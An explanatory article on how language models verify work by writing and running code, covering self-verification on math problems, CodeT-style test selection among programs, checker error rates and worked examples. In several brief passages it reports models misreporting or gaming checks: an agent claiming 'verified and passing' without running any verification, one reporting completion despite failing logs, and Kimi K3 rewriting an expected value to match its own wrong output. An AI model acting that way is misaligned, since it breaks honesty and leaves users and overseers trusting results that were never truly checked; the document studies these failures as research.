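# How code-based verification depends on a model's ability to understand and write code

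## What code-based verification is and where coding ability enters

In code-based verification, a language model checks work by writing a program, running it, and using the result as evidence about whether the work is correct. The work can be the answer to a mathematics problem, another program, or whatever an AI agent has done in a database or a code repository. The program that checks the work is the checker (many papers call it a verifier), and the model that produced the work is the solver. Often the same model produces the work and then writes the checker.

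A pipeline can also have a language model judge the work instead of running a program. Such judges tend to approve too much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, reports 33.6% false positives (wrong answers that pass) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers that fail) for one model judge on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate of another judge, the older model Llama-3-70B, to 80.6%. A program that computes a greatest common divisor returns the same number whatever phrases surround the answer, which is much of the reason to use code.

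The division of labour comes from earlier work on solving problems. *PAL* (2022) had a model translate a problem into a Python program and left the solving to the interpreter, the software that executes Python, because models of the time often got the arithmetic wrong even after breaking the problem down correctly. On GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with big numbers, OpenAI's Codex scored 23.1 when it reasoned in prose and 61.2 when it wrote a program, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026). The survey also notes a limit of the method, which is that "an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program", so a mistake in translating the problem into code carries through to the result.

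### The steps, and what goes wrong at each

The model reads the task, decides what would show that the work is correct, writes the code, runs it, interprets the output and gives a verdict. Running the code makes only the computation reliable, because a working interpreter follows the instructions exactly, though the results can contain rounding errors. Every other step still depends on the model.

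*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gives concrete examples of errors at most of these steps. The study had six models work as agents on finite element programs, which simulate how solid objects deform and vibrate. The agents could run code and test their work before submitting it. The study examined 249 submissions that failed an independent benchmark. Because all 249 failed, they show what the errors look like but can't be used to estimate how often a typical run contains one.

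To verify its work with code, a model must first understand the task correctly. When Kimi K3 was asked to compute the stress in a material that hardens as it deforms, it misunderstood one of the material parameters. It made the same mistake in its program and in the results its tests expected, so the program passed those tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

A model can understand the task and still choose a poor test of success. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its simulation of a vibrating solid only on a cube with sides of length one, aligned with the axes. The program passed that test but failed on a distorted shape. Choosing what to check matters just as much when the check is a mathematical proof. Some tools prove that a program meets its specification, which states what a correct program must do. If the model also writes the specification, the proof "certifies whatever the model chose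 to state", as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) puts it, so an incorrect program can pass if the specification is weak.

The model also has to write the verification code correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test that made a sensible comparison, between a computed displacement and the expected one. But it set the permitted difference larger than the expected displacement, so a program that returned zero would have passed. The submitted program failed all six of the Hamdi benchmark's checks.

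A program with errors like these runs without any sign of a problem. *CausalVerify* (2026) measured how often this happens in statistical analyses that seven models wrote to estimate causes and effects. Out of 700 attempts, 274 produced no code or code that crashed, which anyone running them would have noticed. Another 66 ran cleanly but gave a wrong result, which is 15.5% of the 426 that ran. A checker can also run cleanly and give a wrong result, though the programs in this study were analyses, not checkers.

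After running the code, the model has to interpret the output. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a case in which a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could run Python computed an angle as 60 degrees when the right answer was 120. The model wrote a check, which returned False. It attributed the mismatch to the direction of the vectors but kept its answer, even though it had in fact taken one of the vectors backwards. Kimi K3 did something similar in 2026, when it replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output.

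A model can read the output correctly and still give a wrong verdict. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists signs of careless work, including a final message of "verified and passing" after a run with no verification commands, and a report of completion after logs that plainly show failure. A subtler mistake is to rely on tests of an earlier version of the code. GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the new code untested. That code produced a negative value for accumulated plastic strain, which cannot be negative.

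Only one of these steps is coding in the narrow sense. But to choose a good test, a model needs some idea of where such programs usually break, and it must be able to read a program's output to interpret the test's result. When the work being tested is itself a program, understanding that program also helps.

### A worked example

If two positive integers have greatest common divisor 6 and least common multiple 126, the smallest possible value of their sum is 60, from 18 and 42.

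Zhou and colleagues gave this problem to the same GPT-4 system under three conditions. All three runs started from the fact that the product of two numbers equals the product of their greatest common divisor and least common multiple, here 6 × 126 = 756. With no code allowed, the model listed the pairs of numbers that multiply to 756 and chose 21 and 36, whose sum is 57, overlooking a smaller sum in its own list. Limited to one piece of code, it searched the same pairs without error and returned 27 and 28, whose sum is 55. This answer was wrong because the code required only that the product be 756, and the greatest common divisor of 27 and 28 is 1, not 6.

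With no restriction on code, the model got 60, although its program was faulty. The program was meant to keep only pairs in which both numbers are multiples of 6, but it tested only the smaller number, so 12 and 63 stayed on the list. This didn't affect the answer, because the model was looking for the minimum sum and theirs is 75.

Now suppose that a solver hands over a pair and a model has to write the checker. Here are three attempts in Python.

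```python
from math import gcd, lcm

def product_check(m, n):
    return m * n == 756

def constraint_check(m, n):
    return gcd(m, n) == 6 and lcm(m, n) == 126

def full_check(m, n):
    sums = [a + b for a in range(1, 127) for b in range(1, 127)
            if constraint_check(a, b)]
    return constraint_check(m, n) and m + n == min(sums)
```

All three run without error. Their verdicts on five pairs differ:

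| Pair | Sum | Product check | Constraint check | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 28 | 55 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 21, 36 | 57 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 12, 63 | 75 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 6, 126 | 132 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 18, 42 | 60 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Every correct pair passes the product check, but so do many incorrect ones. It would have confirmed the answer of 55, and a model that had just used the product to solve the problem might well write this check. The constraint check covers both conditions in the question but not whether the sum is the least possible, so it accepts 6 and 126. The full check searches every pair up to 126 and compares the sum with the smallest one it finds among pairs that meet both conditions. Searching up to 126 is enough because neither number can exceed their least common multiple.

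The full check also contains a complete solution to the problem. A model could test whether a given pair meets the two conditions with one line of code, without knowing how to find the pair. Checking that the pair's sum is the least possible means accounting for all the other pairs, which here took as much work as solving the problem.

### Four uses

This example shows the simplest use of code-based verification, which is checking an answer. The same model may both solve the problem and write the checker, as in the self-verification method that Zhou and colleagues later proposed.

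Another use is choosing between programs. The solver writes several candidates, a model writes tests for them, and the pipeline keeps a candidate that does well on the tests. Each test needs an expected result, and the source of that result is called the oracle. A model can also judge one program at a time. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the model receives a problem and a candidate, then writes and runs its own tests in a sandbox, without access to the official tests or a reference solution. It then submits a verdict, such as "Accepted" or "Wrong Answer". For most kinds of failure, it also submits a short program that generates an input meant to expose the fault. An external judge checks the verdict by running the candidate on the official tests.

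Code can also check an agent's work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write checkers for 222 tasks in which an agent calls software tools, changes the state of an environment such as a customer's account, or edits a code repository. These tasks are harder to check than a numerical answer because a solver needs to find only one valid way of doing the task, while the checker has to accept every valid way and reject everything invalid.

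The last use is supplying rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Here the checker's result determines the reward, so a faulty checker can repeatedly reward the same violation or discard a valid solution, as Yin and colleagues point out.

### Errors, rates and the share of accepted answers that are correct

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes something wrong, as the product check did with 27 and 28, and a false rejection when it fails something right. For example, a checker that compared the solver's pair with the literal text "18, 42" would reject "42, 18".

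Code-based verification can also return no verdict. Yin and colleagues count a missing checker, a timeout, a crash and unreadable output as no verdict. They do not count a checker that catches its own internal error and returns FAIL, since that is formally a decision. This matters because a checker that breaks on every input and reports FAIL each time will reject all incorrect work without having checked any of it. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the model can deliberately withhold a verdict by returning "Uncertain" when it finds no effective way to verify its answer.

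A checker's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct work it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect work it rejects. On the four wrong pairs in the table, the product check has a TNR of 0%, the constraint check 75% and the full check 100%. All three accept the one correct pair, so testing them on that pair alone would not show any difference between them.

Someone who relies on a checker usually wants a different number, the share of accepted answers that are correct. It depends on both rates and on p, the share of answers that were correct before any checking:

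share correct among accepted = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·(1 − TNR))

The numerator is the number of correct answers that pass, and the denominator adds the wrong answers that pass. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones will accept 63 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. So 63 of the 66 accepted answers, or 95.5%, are correct. The 34 rejected answers include 7 correct ones.

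With a weaker solver, a smaller share of the answers the same checker accepts are correct. If only 30 of the 100 answers are correct, 27 right answers and 7 wrong ones pass, and the share falls to 79.4%. If only 10 are correct, 9 right and 9 wrong answers pass, so the share is 50%. A checker improves on the solver only if it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A checker that accepts every answer, as the product check does for all five pairs in the table, leaves the share of correct answers unchanged.

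Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give this formula for language models that judge answers in words, but the arithmetic is the same for a program. They call the improvement over the solver's accuracy the verifier gain, which is 25.5 percentage points in the example with 70 correct answers. If the solver retries until the checker accepts an answer, the improvement approaches this gain as the number of allowed attempts grows. When they ran such retry loops on 144 pairs of solver and verifier, the predicted gain matched the real one more closely with ten attempts than with three.

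In a retry loop, rejecting correct answers mainly slows the loop, while accepting wrong ones lowers precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) holds that rejected correct answers "cost throughput, not precision", which is nearly right. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and the verifier's true positive and true negative rates are both 90%. Precision is then 95.5%, and the loop needs about 1.5 attempts per accepted answer. Cutting the true positive rate to 50% lowers precision only to 92.1% but raises the number of attempts to about 2.6. Cutting the true negative rate to 50% instead lowers precision to 80.8%.

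The formula counts every wrong answer that the checker does not reject as accepted, so missing verdicts can distort its result. Suppose the checker accepts 3 of the 30 wrong answers, rejects 21 and crashes on 6. Yin and colleagues keep crashes in the denominator, which makes the true negative rate (TNR) 70%, and the formula then gives 87.5%. The real share of accepted answers that are correct is still 63 out of 66, or about 95%. Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing 1 − TNR with the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

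The rates must also hold for the answers this particular solver produces, which is a harder condition to meet. If the solver and checker share an error, the checker's true negative rate can be far lower on the solver's mistakes than on mistakes from other sources.

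## Checking an answer with code the model writes

Zhou and colleagues' method, explicit code-based self-verification, takes one sentence of prompting. In 2023 they told GPT-4 Code Interpreter, the version of GPT-4 that could run Python, to solve each problem step by step with code, and added "please verify your answer using code interpreter". The prompt has no worked examples or instructions on how to verify, and the method doesn't use a second model.

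### From verdict to final answer

The check returns one of three verdicts: True, False or Uncertain. After True or Uncertain, the model gives the answer it has. After False, it works out a new solution and checks that, and it continues until a check returns True. Sometimes the model doesn't revise its solution after False, or doesn't check again, and submits an answer even though its last verdict was False.

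One problem asks for the smallest positive integer x for which 100,000,000/x⁴ is less than 1. Without self-verification, the model rearranged the inequality to get x greater than the fourth root of 100,000,000, computed the root as 100, and answered 100. With self-verification, it made the same mistake but then wrote a line of code that substituted 100 into the original inequality. The left-hand side is 1 when x is 100, so the comparison returned False. The model tried 101, got True, and gave the correct answer.

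That line of code tests only whether a number satisfies the inequality, so it would also have returned True for 102. The answer is still correct, but the argument for it isn't in the code. The left-hand side shrinks as x grows, so since 100 fails, every smaller positive integer fails too.

### Voting weighted by verdict

A common way to raise accuracy is to have a model solve a problem several times and take the most frequent answer. Zhou and colleagues give each vote a weight that depends on its verdict:

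Score(a) = w_T·n_T(a) + w_U·n_U(a) + w_F·n_F(a)

Here n_T(a) is the number of solutions with answer a and verdict True, and n_U(a) and n_F(a) are the same counts for Uncertain and False. The method picks the answer with the highest score. If all three weights are 1, this is ordinary majority voting.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the rule with the 39th decimal digit of 1/19. The decimals repeat every 18 digits, so the 39th is the same as the third, which is 2. Suppose four of ten solutions give 2 and six give 5, and the weights are 1 for True, 0.5 for Uncertain and 0.2 for False.

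| Answer | True | Uncertain | False | Plain vote | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 |

Plain voting picks 5, while weighted voting picks 2. With the other weights fixed, the correct answer wins as long as a False vote counts for less than 0.5. On real problems, voting with these weights beat plain voting at every number of samples tried. Giving False the highest weight did worse than plain voting, as expected if the verdicts are informative.

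### How much of the gain came from checking

The main test was MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with progressive-hint prompting | 53.90% |
| Code Interpreter, one solution, no check | 69.69% |
| Code Interpreter, one solution, check in plain language | 69.29% |
| Code Interpreter, one solution, check in code | 73.54% |
| Code Interpreter, 16 solutions, no checks, plain vote | 79.88% |
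| Code Interpreter, 16 solutions, checks in code, plain vote | 83.54% |
| Code Interpreter, 16 solutions, checks in code, weighted vote | 84.32% |

The 2023 abstract reports a rise from 53.9% to 84.3%, but most of that gain doesn't come from checking. The starting figure is for an earlier prompting method that used GPT-4 without the Code Interpreter. Switching to the Code Interpreter accounts for 15.79 of the 30.42 points. Only part of this comes from running code, since the Code Interpreter scored 60.80% when the prompt told it not to use code. Sampling 16 solutions and taking a plain vote adds 10.19 points, checking adds 3.66, and weighting the votes adds the last 0.78.

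So checking added about four points, with or without sampling. Sixteen checked solutions take more computation than sixteen unchecked ones, so the benefit might be smaller if both methods used the same amount of computation.

The comparison with plain language is better evidence for using code, because the model had to verify its work in both conditions. Verifying in plain language lowered accuracy in four of the seven subjects. In one case, the model had to check its answer of 302,064 for the sum of 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1 for n from 8 to 23. It wrote that it couldn't add the terms without a calculator or a programming language, but returned True because its method looked right. A short loop would have given the correct sum, 327,680.

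The benefit of checking in code also varied by subject. Scores rose 8.4 points in number theory but only 0.6 in geometry, from 53.4% to 54.0%, although geometry had plenty of room to improve. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because geometry often requires working with images. Geometry answers may also be harder to check in code because there is often no equation to substitute them into.

### What a True verdict is worth

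To measure the verdicts themselves, Zhou and colleagues sorted answers into a confusion matrix, leaving out those with the verdict Uncertain:

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict True | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Verdict False | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The appendix defines these four cells but gives no counts for them. The paper reports precision and recall, averaged over five solutions per problem. Precision, TP/(TP + FP), was 95.88%, so about 24 out of 25 answers marked True were correct. Recall, or the true positive rate, TP/(TP + FN), was 79.11%, so about one in five correct answers was marked False. Throwing away every answer marked False would discard these correct answers too, which is a reason to give those votes a low weight instead of none.

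The paper doesn't report a true negative rate, but we can use the formula for precision to estimate it at about 91%, if the answers marked True or False were correct as often as all answers were (73.54%).

Zhou and colleagues infer from the high precision that accuracy could rise a lot if more solutions reached the verdict True. This doesn't follow, because True verdicts are probably more common on easy problems, and getting more of them on hard problems might lower the precision.

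In a random sample of 100 problems, the model's check was faulty far more often when its first answer was wrong and it needed the check. The first answer was right on 81 problems, and the check was faulty on 5 of those (6%). On the other 19, the check was faulty 12 times (63%), and it was sound and led to the right answer 7 times. Most of the 12 faulty checks presumably ended in False or Uncertain, because otherwise the precision of True verdicts could hardly be so high.

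Code can also return True because it repeats the solution's reasoning. In the angle problem from the previous section, the right answer is 120 degrees, and one run gave 60. In another run, the model took both vectors in the right direction and correctly computed the angle from their lengths and their dot product, which is −27. Its check multiplied the lengths by the cosine of 120 degrees, got −27 again, and returned True. This check only ran the same formula backwards. If the model had reversed one vector, the dot product would have been 27 and the angle 60 degrees, and the check would still have returned True. The run that gave 60 degrees used a different check, which returned False because it was based on the lengths of the triangle's sides, and these don't depend on the direction of the vectors.

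### Substituting the answer or solving again

Zhou and colleagues sorted the model's checks for 50 problems into four kinds. In half of them, the model substituted its answer into the problem to see whether it met the conditions. In 22%, it solved the problem again by another method. In 18%, it rechecked the parts of its solution, and in 10%, it compared its answer with a numerical approximation.

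Checking an answer by substitution usually requires less of the model. In one problem, the minimum value of cos 2x − 2a(1 + cos x) is −1/2, and the task is to find a. The model proposed a = −0.25, and its check evaluated the function at 1,000 points and took the smallest value. Writing that code requires knowing what a minimum is, but not how to derive a. The check can expose the error because the minimum at a = −0.25 is about −0.531, not −1/2. The correct value of a is √3 − 2, or about −0.268. However, the code must compare the values closely enough, since a check that allowed a difference of 0.05 would have accepted the wrong answer.

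Solving a problem again depends more on the model's understanding than substituting the answer back does, because the second solution needs its own correct method. That method is sometimes easy to find. To check the value of 100 − 99 + 98 − 97 and so on down to 1, the model wrote a loop that added the terms one at a time, exactly as the question describes. But if the model can't find a correct method for a harder problem the first time, it may not find one the second time either. A disagreement between the two solutions is also harder to interpret, since either could be wrong, whereas a failed substitution means the error is in the answer or in the few lines that restate the problem.

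Agreement between two different methods is good evidence that an answer is correct, because they are unlikely to produce the same wrong number unless both are based on the same misreading of the question.

Substitution tests only the answers it receives, so it can't detect missing ones. One MATH problem asks for the sum of all positive integers r whose least common multiple with 700 is 7,000. The model found 1,000 and 7,000, and its check confirmed that both work. Their sum, 8,000, is correct, but a solution with only 7,000 would have passed the same check. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a solver has to find all the real roots of an equation and returns 2 and −1. Both satisfy the equation, but the solver missed −2 because it took only one solution from x² = 4. To catch such omissions, the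 checker also has to test whether the list of answers is complete.

### Answer checkers that run code, 2025 and 2026

The 2023 paper tested only GPT-4 Code Interpreter, and its conclusion lists this as a limitation. The version published in 2024 added two much weaker open models, which also improved. Later work has tested more models and changed how they write the check.

One change is to hide the answer from the model while it writes the check, so that it is less likely to copy the solution's reasoning. *ProgCo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with checks that work back from a proposed answer to the facts in the question. If a book cost $19.50 after a 25% discount, for example, the check takes a proposed original price, subtracts 25% and compares the result with $19.50. By default, the model traces the check's code itself instead of running it. Up to three rounds of checking and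 correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 77.2% to 80.0%, and letting it pass difficult calculations to Python raised this to 81.2%. A wrong check can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so after a failure the model revises the check as well as the answer.

Another change is to separate the mathematics from the programming. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AMTFV* that a model writing a check directly as a program has to handle details such as loop boundaries and numerical precision before it has fully worked out what to verify. The check then depends on the model's coding ability. In their method, one agent states in mathematical terms what to compute, and another turns that request into a call to a tool such as SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In one example, the proposed answer for a total cost is 8c + 6. The first agent asks for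 the difference between the true total and 8c + 6 to be simplified. The result is c, not zero, so the answer is wrong.

Subtracting in this way also avoids the common mistake of comparing expressions with Python's == operator. In a case from *T1* (2025), a study of small models, a check simplified two expressions and compared them with ==. It rejected a correct answer because the expressions were equal in value but different in form.

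AMTFV raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Flash, with extended thinking switched off, from 44.1% to 61.2% on 170 competition problems. With ordinary Python checks, using Song and colleagues' method, accuracy reached 52.9%. Across seven model settings, AMTFV corrected 18.4% of the wrong answers and made 2.8% of the right ones wrong. The Python checks corrected 12.2% and made 4.2% wrong.

With thinking on, the same DeepSeek model started at 88.8%, and AMTFV raised it only to 89.4%, a gain of one problem. The model had already solved every problem in four of the five sets, so changing an answer in those sets could only do harm. Ordinary Python checks lowered its accuracy to 88.2%, and a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its work in plain language lowered it to 83.5%. A checker's false rejections matter more when the solver is stronger, because there are more correct answers to spoil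 and fewer wrong ones to fix.

The process verification method that Zou, Wei and colleagues published in November 2026 addresses incomplete answers. It breaks a solution into claims, adds claims about completeness where the problem requires it, and checks them in order, using Python tools when needed. When a claim fails, the checking stops and the model reworks the solution from that point. On the same five problem sets, the method raised the average accuracy of four 2026 models from 42.2% to 63.8%. Of 680 answers, it corrected 152 and changed 5 from right to wrong.

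In the same experiment, ordinary Python checks averaged 49.4%, slightly below the 50.3% of the plain-language method that had done so badly with the thinking model. What the code checked therefore seems to have mattered more than the use of code. On one model, the process method used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with 36,000 for the plain-language method.

These methods correct a model's own answers, but the same tools can help a model judge answers from elsewhere. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested models as judges without giving them a reference answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash was more accurate when it could run code, improving from 61.9% to 67.1% when it scored responses one at a time and from 74.8% to 78.0% when it chose between two. In the one-at-a-time test, its accuracy rose from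 79.5% to 86.0% on mathematics but fell from 63.0% to 58.7% on programming problems. Small Qwen3 models gained less than a point or got worse until Xu and colleagues trained them to use the tool.

When a correct answer is available, the model only has to check whether a new answer matches it. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) trains a model to do this for scientific answers by running Python, for example when two formulas look different but have the same value. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) instead learns a small set of Python checks to use on many outputs.

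A checking tool is of little use if the model doesn't call it. Zhou and colleagues' prompt asks for a check on every problem, but a pipeline can leave the choice to the model. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, compared the two policies on 31 problems with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In half of the trials, they arranged for one tool result to be secretly replaced with a plausible but false one. Without a verification step, accuracy was 100% in the unaltered trials, but after a false result it fell to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. Requiring a review before the final answer brought both models back to 100%.

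When verification was optional, accuracy in the trials with a false result stayed between 79% and 85%. The models asked a fresh copy of themselves to review a result in only 7 of 54 such trials. In 19 of 55, they used a tool that checks results by a different calculation. The perfect score for compulsory review probably overstates its effectiveness. Each fault occurred only once, so in 11 of 55 trials the model repeated the call and received the true result, and the problems were easy enough to solve without tools.

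In one of the reviewed trials, the tool returned only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0. Substituting 8 into the equation would have confirmed that root without showing that another was missing. Haiku used the fact that a quadratic usually has two roots, factored the expression and found the other root, 3.

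## Choosing between programs with tests the model writes

Majority voting is harder with programs than with mathematical answers because two correct programs may share almost no code. They should still give the same results, so a pipeline can run all the candidate programs on the same tests.

Choosing between programs matters because models often write a correct program on some attempts but not on others. In 2022, one version of OpenAI's Codex solved 33.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it wrote at least one correct program for 77.4% of the problems. Someone who needs a single program benefits from the extra attempts only if the pipeline can pick out a correct program.

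### How CodeT picks a program

In *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the same model writes the programs and the tests. For each problem, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes a number of programs, 100 in the HumanEval experiments.
2. The model writes tests. The prompt describes the function, leaves its body empty and ends with the word `assert`, so the model continues with an input and the output it expects. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 continuations and kept up to five tests from each.
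3. The pipeline runs every program on every test.
4. It groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and returns any program from the group with the highest score.

The model writes the expected outputs for the tests, and nobody checks them. The method instead assumes that the programs and tests are independent samples from the model, and that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so they rarely pass the same tests by chance.

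CodeT scores each group of programs by both the number of programs in it and the number of tests they pass, because either count alone can mislead. One HumanEval problem asks whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while a group of 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold passed 226. Ranking by tests alone would put the incorrect group first. Multiplying the two counts gives the correct group a score of 13,298 and the incorrect group 6,780, so CodeT chose a correct program.

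With the strongest Codex model of the time, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. Today's models solve far more of these problems on the first attempt, but the method is still in use. *SPARK* (2026) ranks programs by CodeT's score and uses measures of code quality to break ties.

### When a shared bug wins

Suppose the task is to return the square of a number, and the model writes five programs. Two of them square the number and three double it. The model also writes five tests:

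| Test | Two programs that square | Three programs that double |
|---|---|---|
| `square(0) == 0` | pass | pass |
| `square(2) == 4` | pass | pass |
| `square(3) == 9` | pass | fail |
| `square(3) == 6` | fail | pass |
| `square(5) == 10` | fail | pass |
| CodeT score | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

CodeT returns a program that doubles. Both of its assumptions fail because the wrong programs all share a bug and two of the tests encode it. This can easily happen when one model misreads the task and writes both the programs and the tests. Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" if some generated program passes it but the reference solution doesn't, as with the last two tests.

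Deleting the toxic tests would only tie the scores, at 2 × 3 and 3 × 2. To win, the correct programs would also need another test that only they pass, such as `square(5) == 25`. If the toxic tests stayed, the correct programs would need four added tests of that kind to win, by 14 to 12.

Something similar happened on a real HumanEval problem, which asks for a list sorted in ascending or descending order depending on the "sum( first index value, last index value)", meaning the first number plus the last. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. Three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored only 474. This time, choosing by the number of tests passed alone would have picked a correct program.

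On 53 of the 164 problems, the weakest of the three Codex models wrote a correct program but CodeT ranked another group of programs first. Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

### What self-written tests add

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, asked whether a small model with many attempts can replace a large model with one. They compressed the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, to 5.6 GB. The 32-billion-parameter model from the same family takes up 65.5 GB. The small model wrote 50 programs per task, and the researchers used CodeT to choose one based on tests the model had written. For comparison, they also chose among 50 programs using tests supplied by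 the benchmark. They then checked whether the chosen program was correct with separate tests that neither method could use.

| Benchmark | 7B, one attempt | 7B, 50 attempts, own tests | 7B, 50 attempts, supplied tests | 32B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
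| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 56.6% |

MBPP+ and HumanEval+ consist of short Python functions, LiveCodeBench of recent competition problems, and BigCodeBench of tasks that call various software libraries. The model's own tests helped on all four, and with them the 7B model scored between 3.2 points below the 32B model and slightly above it. Across 58 combinations of model and benchmark, excluding LiveCodeBench, the tests added a median of 7.3 percentage points to the accuracy of a single attempt. The middle half of the gains ranged from 3.3 to 11.4 points.

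Supplied tests helped more than the model's own. On BigCodeBench they added 21.6 points, three times as much. This probably overstates their advantage a little, because Galanti and colleagues used some of each task's official tests to choose a program and others to compute the final score. A user's tests might match the scoring tests less closely.

The model can also fail to produce usable tests. On LiveCodeBench, a newer 27B Qwen model produced usable tests for only 2.3% of tasks when the prompt asked for a single JSON array, because the output often reached the length limit before the array was complete. Asking for one test per line raised this to 75.4%, because the tests completed before the limit could still be used. When no tests are usable, the pipeline returns the program to which the model gave the highest average probability.

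### Where the correct programs get lost

Galanti and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a pipeline may return a wrong program:

- **Generation failure:** none of the candidates is correct.
- **Test-discrimination failure:** there is a correct candidate, but it passes and fails the same tests as a wrong one.
- **Aggregation failure:** the tests do separate the correct candidates from the wrong ones, but the selection rule makes the wrong choice.

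The squaring example is an aggregation failure, because the two kinds of program have different test results. If the model had written only the tests for 0 and 2, it would have been a test-discrimination failure. If all five programs had doubled the number, it would have been a generation failure.

To measure how often each happens, Galanti and colleagues calculate two upper bounds on accuracy. The pool limit is the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, which is how well a selector would do if it knew which programs were correct. The test limit is the best accuracy possible for a selector that sees only which tests each program passes. This selector always picks the most promising pattern of passes and fails, but it can't distinguish between programs with the same pattern. The losses are then:

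- generation failures = 100% − pool limit
- test-discrimination failures = pool limit − test limit
- aggregation failures = test limit − actual accuracy

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with 500 candidates per task. The final column below follows from their other figures.

| Benchmark | Correct program chosen | Lost to the selection rule | Lost to the tests | No correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
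| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 20% |

On LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks had no correct program even after 500 attempts, so better tests or a better selection rule could not have helped. On BigCodeBench, the tests accounted for more than twice as much of the loss as the selection rule, because many wrong programs gave the same test results as correct ones.

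More sampling doesn't solve this problem. With 50 candidates, the uncompressed 7B model scored 77.5% on MBPP+, 84.1% on HumanEval+, 28.0% on LiveCodeBench and 56.2% on BigCodeBench. It scored no higher on any of them with 500 candidates, even though the pool limit rose on every benchmark, for example from 37.1% to about 43% on LiveCodeBench. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different samples and differences of about two points can be due to chance. But it suggests that with 500 candidates the model wrote correct programs for more tasks and the pipeline failed to find them.

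*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) shows the same problem in model-written programs for the industrial computers that control machinery. In 69 cases, the selection stage missed a program that passed the benchmark. A failing program had passed more self-tests in 21 of these cases and had fewer output mismatches in 7. In 26, the self-tests didn't run properly or produced no score. The other 15 were ties, and in 13 of those the passing program and the chosen one behaved identically on the tests. Correcting the expected outputs would not have distinguished the two programs in those 13 cases, so the model needed to test other inputs.

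### Better tests or a better selection rule

One remedy is to have a stronger model write the tests, which made a large difference in one study and little in another. In 2022, Chen and colleagues gave CodeGen, a weaker open model, tests written by the strongest Codex model, and its accuracy on HumanEval was 11.0 points higher than with its own tests. When Galanti and colleagues replaced their 7B test writer with the 32B model, accuracy changed by 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. They conclude that whichever model writes the tests, they leave out behaviour that would expose some of the wrong programs.

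That experiment didn't include BigCodeBench, where self-written tests fell furthest behind supplied ones. When each model wrote both the programs and the tests on that benchmark, the gap between self-written and supplied tests was 15.0 points for a 3B model and 7.0 for the 32B model. Better programs may explain some of the narrowing, but larger models may also write better tests for harder tasks.

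The number of tests may matter too. The compressed 7B model wrote about 12 tests per task on the two easier benchmarks, while Chen and colleagues allowed up to 500. In their experiments, accuracy rose from 56.5% with ten tests per problem to 65.8% with the full number.

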